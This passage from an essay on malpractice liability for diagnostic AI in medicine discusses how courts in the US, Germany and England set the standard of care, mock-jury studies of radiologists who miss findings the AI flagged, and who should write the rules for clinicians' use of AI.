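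That could be hard on small hospitals. Nearly two-thirds of American hospitals have fewer than 100 beds, and many could not run their own audit for bias. Among hospitals that use AI, 61% had checked a model's accuracy on their own patients and 44% had checked for bias. Palmieri and colleagues also question why thousands of hospitals should each repeat this work, when no hospital examines every new doctor itself. Hospitals rely on state licensing boards for that, but AI has no comparable agency. A shared laboratory could do most of the testing once, though each hospital would still have to check that the software worked with its own scanners.

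### How courts set the standard of care

A patient who sues must generally prove that the doctor owed a duty of care, fell below the required standard and caused the injury. The standard is what a reasonably competent doctor would have done in the circumstances, and courts need expert help to determine it. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) contrast two ways of getting that help. In the United States, each side hires experts and a lay jury usually decides whom to believe. In Germany, the court appoints an independent expert, whose opinion often decides the case.

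In England, judges decide whether a clinician was negligent, using the *Bolam* test of responsible medical opinion. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts under the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published a non-binding statement to guide courts on how existing law applies to AI. According to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?*, professionals may be liable both for using AI negligently and for failing to use it when a competent colleague would have. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) concludes that *Bolam* still applies and that NHS trusts have a non-delegable duty of care, so they remain answerable to the patient even when someone else does the work.

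The Taskforce also expects a developer's liability to grow with the system's autonomy, as Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* reports. This seems fair, but it gives developers a reason to write "a clinician must review every output" into the instructions, even if clinicians don't have time to do it.

The Taskforce thinks English law can resolve most disputes about AI without new legislation. But Browne Jacobson's *AI in healthcare* reports that between 77% and 88% of respondents in every group that answered the UK National Commission's call for evidence called the legal framework insufficient or saw significant gaps in it. Both views could be right, because courts may well be able to resolve disputes whose outcomes doctors could not have predicted.

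There are few decided cases to learn from. 4 Pump Court's *The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) notes that few cases on generative AI have reached the courts, and the GMC has received only a handful of complaints about doctors' use of AI. Lawsuits lag behind technology. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* cites the radiologist Leonard Berlin's data from Cook County, Illinois, where the first lawsuits came more than ten years after ultrasound was introduced, eight years after CT and four years after MRI. The shortage of judgments on diagnostic AI is therefore weak evidence that little has gone wrong.

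### Juries and the radiologist who disagrees

Without real verdicts to study, researchers have asked members of the public to act as jurors. The best-known experiment, by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, appeared in NEJM AI in June 2025. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes the design. More than 1,300 people read about two lawsuits, one over a missed brain bleed and the other over a missed chest abnormality. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five versions. In one, the radiologist had no AI. In the others, the AI either found the abnormality or missed it too, and some participants also learned how often the AI was wrong.

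| Brain bleed case | Share siding with the patient |
|---|---|
| Radiologist had no AI | Just over 56% |
| AI missed the bleed too | 50% |
| AI missed it too, and jurors knew its error rate | About 33% |
| AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version, but the share of jurors who blamed the radiologist was nearly 20 percentage points higher when the AI had found the overlooked bleed. The error rate in the table is the false omission rate, the share of the AI's "normal" results that are wrong. Jurors who knew this rate were more forgiving, probably because it reminded them that some bleeds are hard to see.

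A follow-up study, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, tested whether the way a radiologist works with AI affects jurors' decisions. All 282 participants, acting as jurors, read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. The radiologist either read the scan once, with the AI's result already visible, or read it before seeing the result and again afterwards. After the single reading, 106 of 142 jurors (75%) sided with the patient, compared with 74 of 140 (53%) after the double reading. The true difference could plausibly be from 11 to 33 percentage points.

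The second radiologist helped the patient no more than the first did, so jurors were giving credit for the procedure. This gives radiologists a selfish reason to follow a recording rule, which would make the rule easier to enforce. But the study can't show whether jurors valued having a reading before the AI was used or simply having an extra reading, a distinction that matters to a hospital short of staff.

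Experiments on treatment have found a milder effect. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor who accepted or rejected an AI's advice and whose patient was then harmed. Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors. In the story, an AI recommends a standard or non-standard dose of chemotherapy for a woman with ovarian cancer, and the doctor then chooses one of the two. Participants rated how reasonable the doctor's choice was, from 1 to 7.

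The Americans rated the reasonableness of the standard dose at 5.45 on average when the AI had recommended it and 5.03 when the AI had recommended the non-standard dose. They rated the non-standard dose at 5.16 when the AI had recommended it and 4.74 when it had recommended the standard one. The AI's agreement therefore raised the average rating by about 0.4 points whichever dose the doctor gave. German doctors, who might serve as court experts, also judged the non-standard dose more reasonable when the AI had recommended it. The differences were modest, and every group's average was above the midpoint of the scale, even for the lowest-rated choice.

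### Whether liability pushes clinicians to follow the AI

When software marks a film on which the radiologist sees nothing, the legally safe course is to follow the marking. If the radiologist dismisses it and the patient has cancer, a jury may well be harsh. If the radiologist orders a CT and the patient is healthy, the patient has had some worry and a dose of radiation but will rarely sue. Grayson Baird, who worked on both jury studies, says in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that such biases discourage radiologists from disagreeing with AI, and that patients and the health system bear the cost of the extra tests.

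The experiments provide less evidence about the opposite disagreement, when the software calls a film normal and the radiologist suspects a tumour. In the version where both missed the bleed, the radiologist had seen nothing to report. A radiologist who saw something, wrote it down and then deferred to the software would presumably do much worse in court. So liability probably pushes radiologists to accept the software's alarms more than its all-clears. This would cause unnecessary scans, but it may also save some patients whose tumours the radiologist would have dismissed.

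These are judgments by people reading short written scenarios. Penn State notes that most malpractice claims settle out of court, where lawyers and insurers negotiate. No jury study measures what doctors do. The closest evidence is the earlier experiment in which radiologists raised more false alarms when they expected the AI's results to stay on file.

A hospital could reduce the pressure by recording the software's local error rates, so that a court can see how often its alarms are false. A rule requiring a second reader when the radiologist and the software disagree would help more, because it would protect the radiologist and give the patient another chance at a correct diagnosis.

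### Objections to leaving it to the profession

A profession that writes its own duties may favor its own interests. Pierce reports in *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert* that the American Medical Association adopted policies calling for regulations that require any use of AI in health care to be physician-led. In its *WMA Statement on Artificial and Augmented Intelligence in Medical Care*, the World Medical Association says doctors should keep ultimate clinical responsibility even in teams with other professions. Nine of the 11 members of the FSMB committee that wrote the 2024 advice had medical degrees.

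Doctors can reply that responsibility brings blame as well as control, and that other possible rule-writers have interests too. Palmieri and colleagues report a worry that a private coalition with many industry members, such as CHAI, could entrench the dominant companies. The objection about self-interest is strongest when the profession decides whether a task needs a doctor at all, because radiologists have a stake in whether software may clear films alone. A device regulator or a legislature should make that decision. The objection is much weaker when radiologists set rules for how carefully they must read, since those rules mostly add to their own work.

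Separate regulators can also leave gaps between professions. A radiographer, a radiologist and a family doctor may all handle the same X-ray, and in Britain the radiographer answers to a different regulator from the other two. For this reason, Smith, Downer and Ives want a single document for all the clinical professions. A joint document could cover duties that every clinician shares, such as reporting errors. But each hospital should write its own rule on who phones whom about an urgent flag, because hospitals divide that work differently. Each regulator could then treat a breach of that rule as a breach of its own code.

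The weak public mandate is harder to answer. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization*, by Jialin Liu and Siru Liu, describes an "unclaimed decision", a choice about a system's purpose, threshold, population or priorities that nobody takes responsibility for justifying to the public. The X-ray software's threshold is an example. Lowering it detects more cancers but also sends more healthy people for a CT. Radiologists can estimate both numbers, but their training gives them no special authority to decide how many unnecessary scans one earlier diagnosis is worth.

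Liu and Liu propose three conditions that an auditor could check: the public can see that the hospital uses the system, the people affected have a say before the hospital fixes the terms of use, and a named person outside the team that runs the system can trigger a review. They also want patients' representatives to have formal power to pause the riskiest systems. They say the proposal still needs testing. Carrying it out would take time, but ordinary people can do the work. They cite two British citizens' juries, each with 18 members who met for five days, which preferred accuracy to explainability in the health scenarios they discussed.

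Professional rules also change slowly. The GMC's current code replaced one from 2013, and the FSMB set up a working group two years after its first advice on AI, but the group has yet to publish guidelines. The usual solution is to keep the general duty in the slow document and the details in one that is easy to amend, as Texas did when it referred to its Medical Board's standards. A national regulator could require clinicians to do their own reading before they see the AI's output, and the hospital could set the time limit at 15 minutes and change it to 10 the following week. The hospital should keep every dated version, because a court considering a missed tumour five years later will need to know which rule applied on the day.
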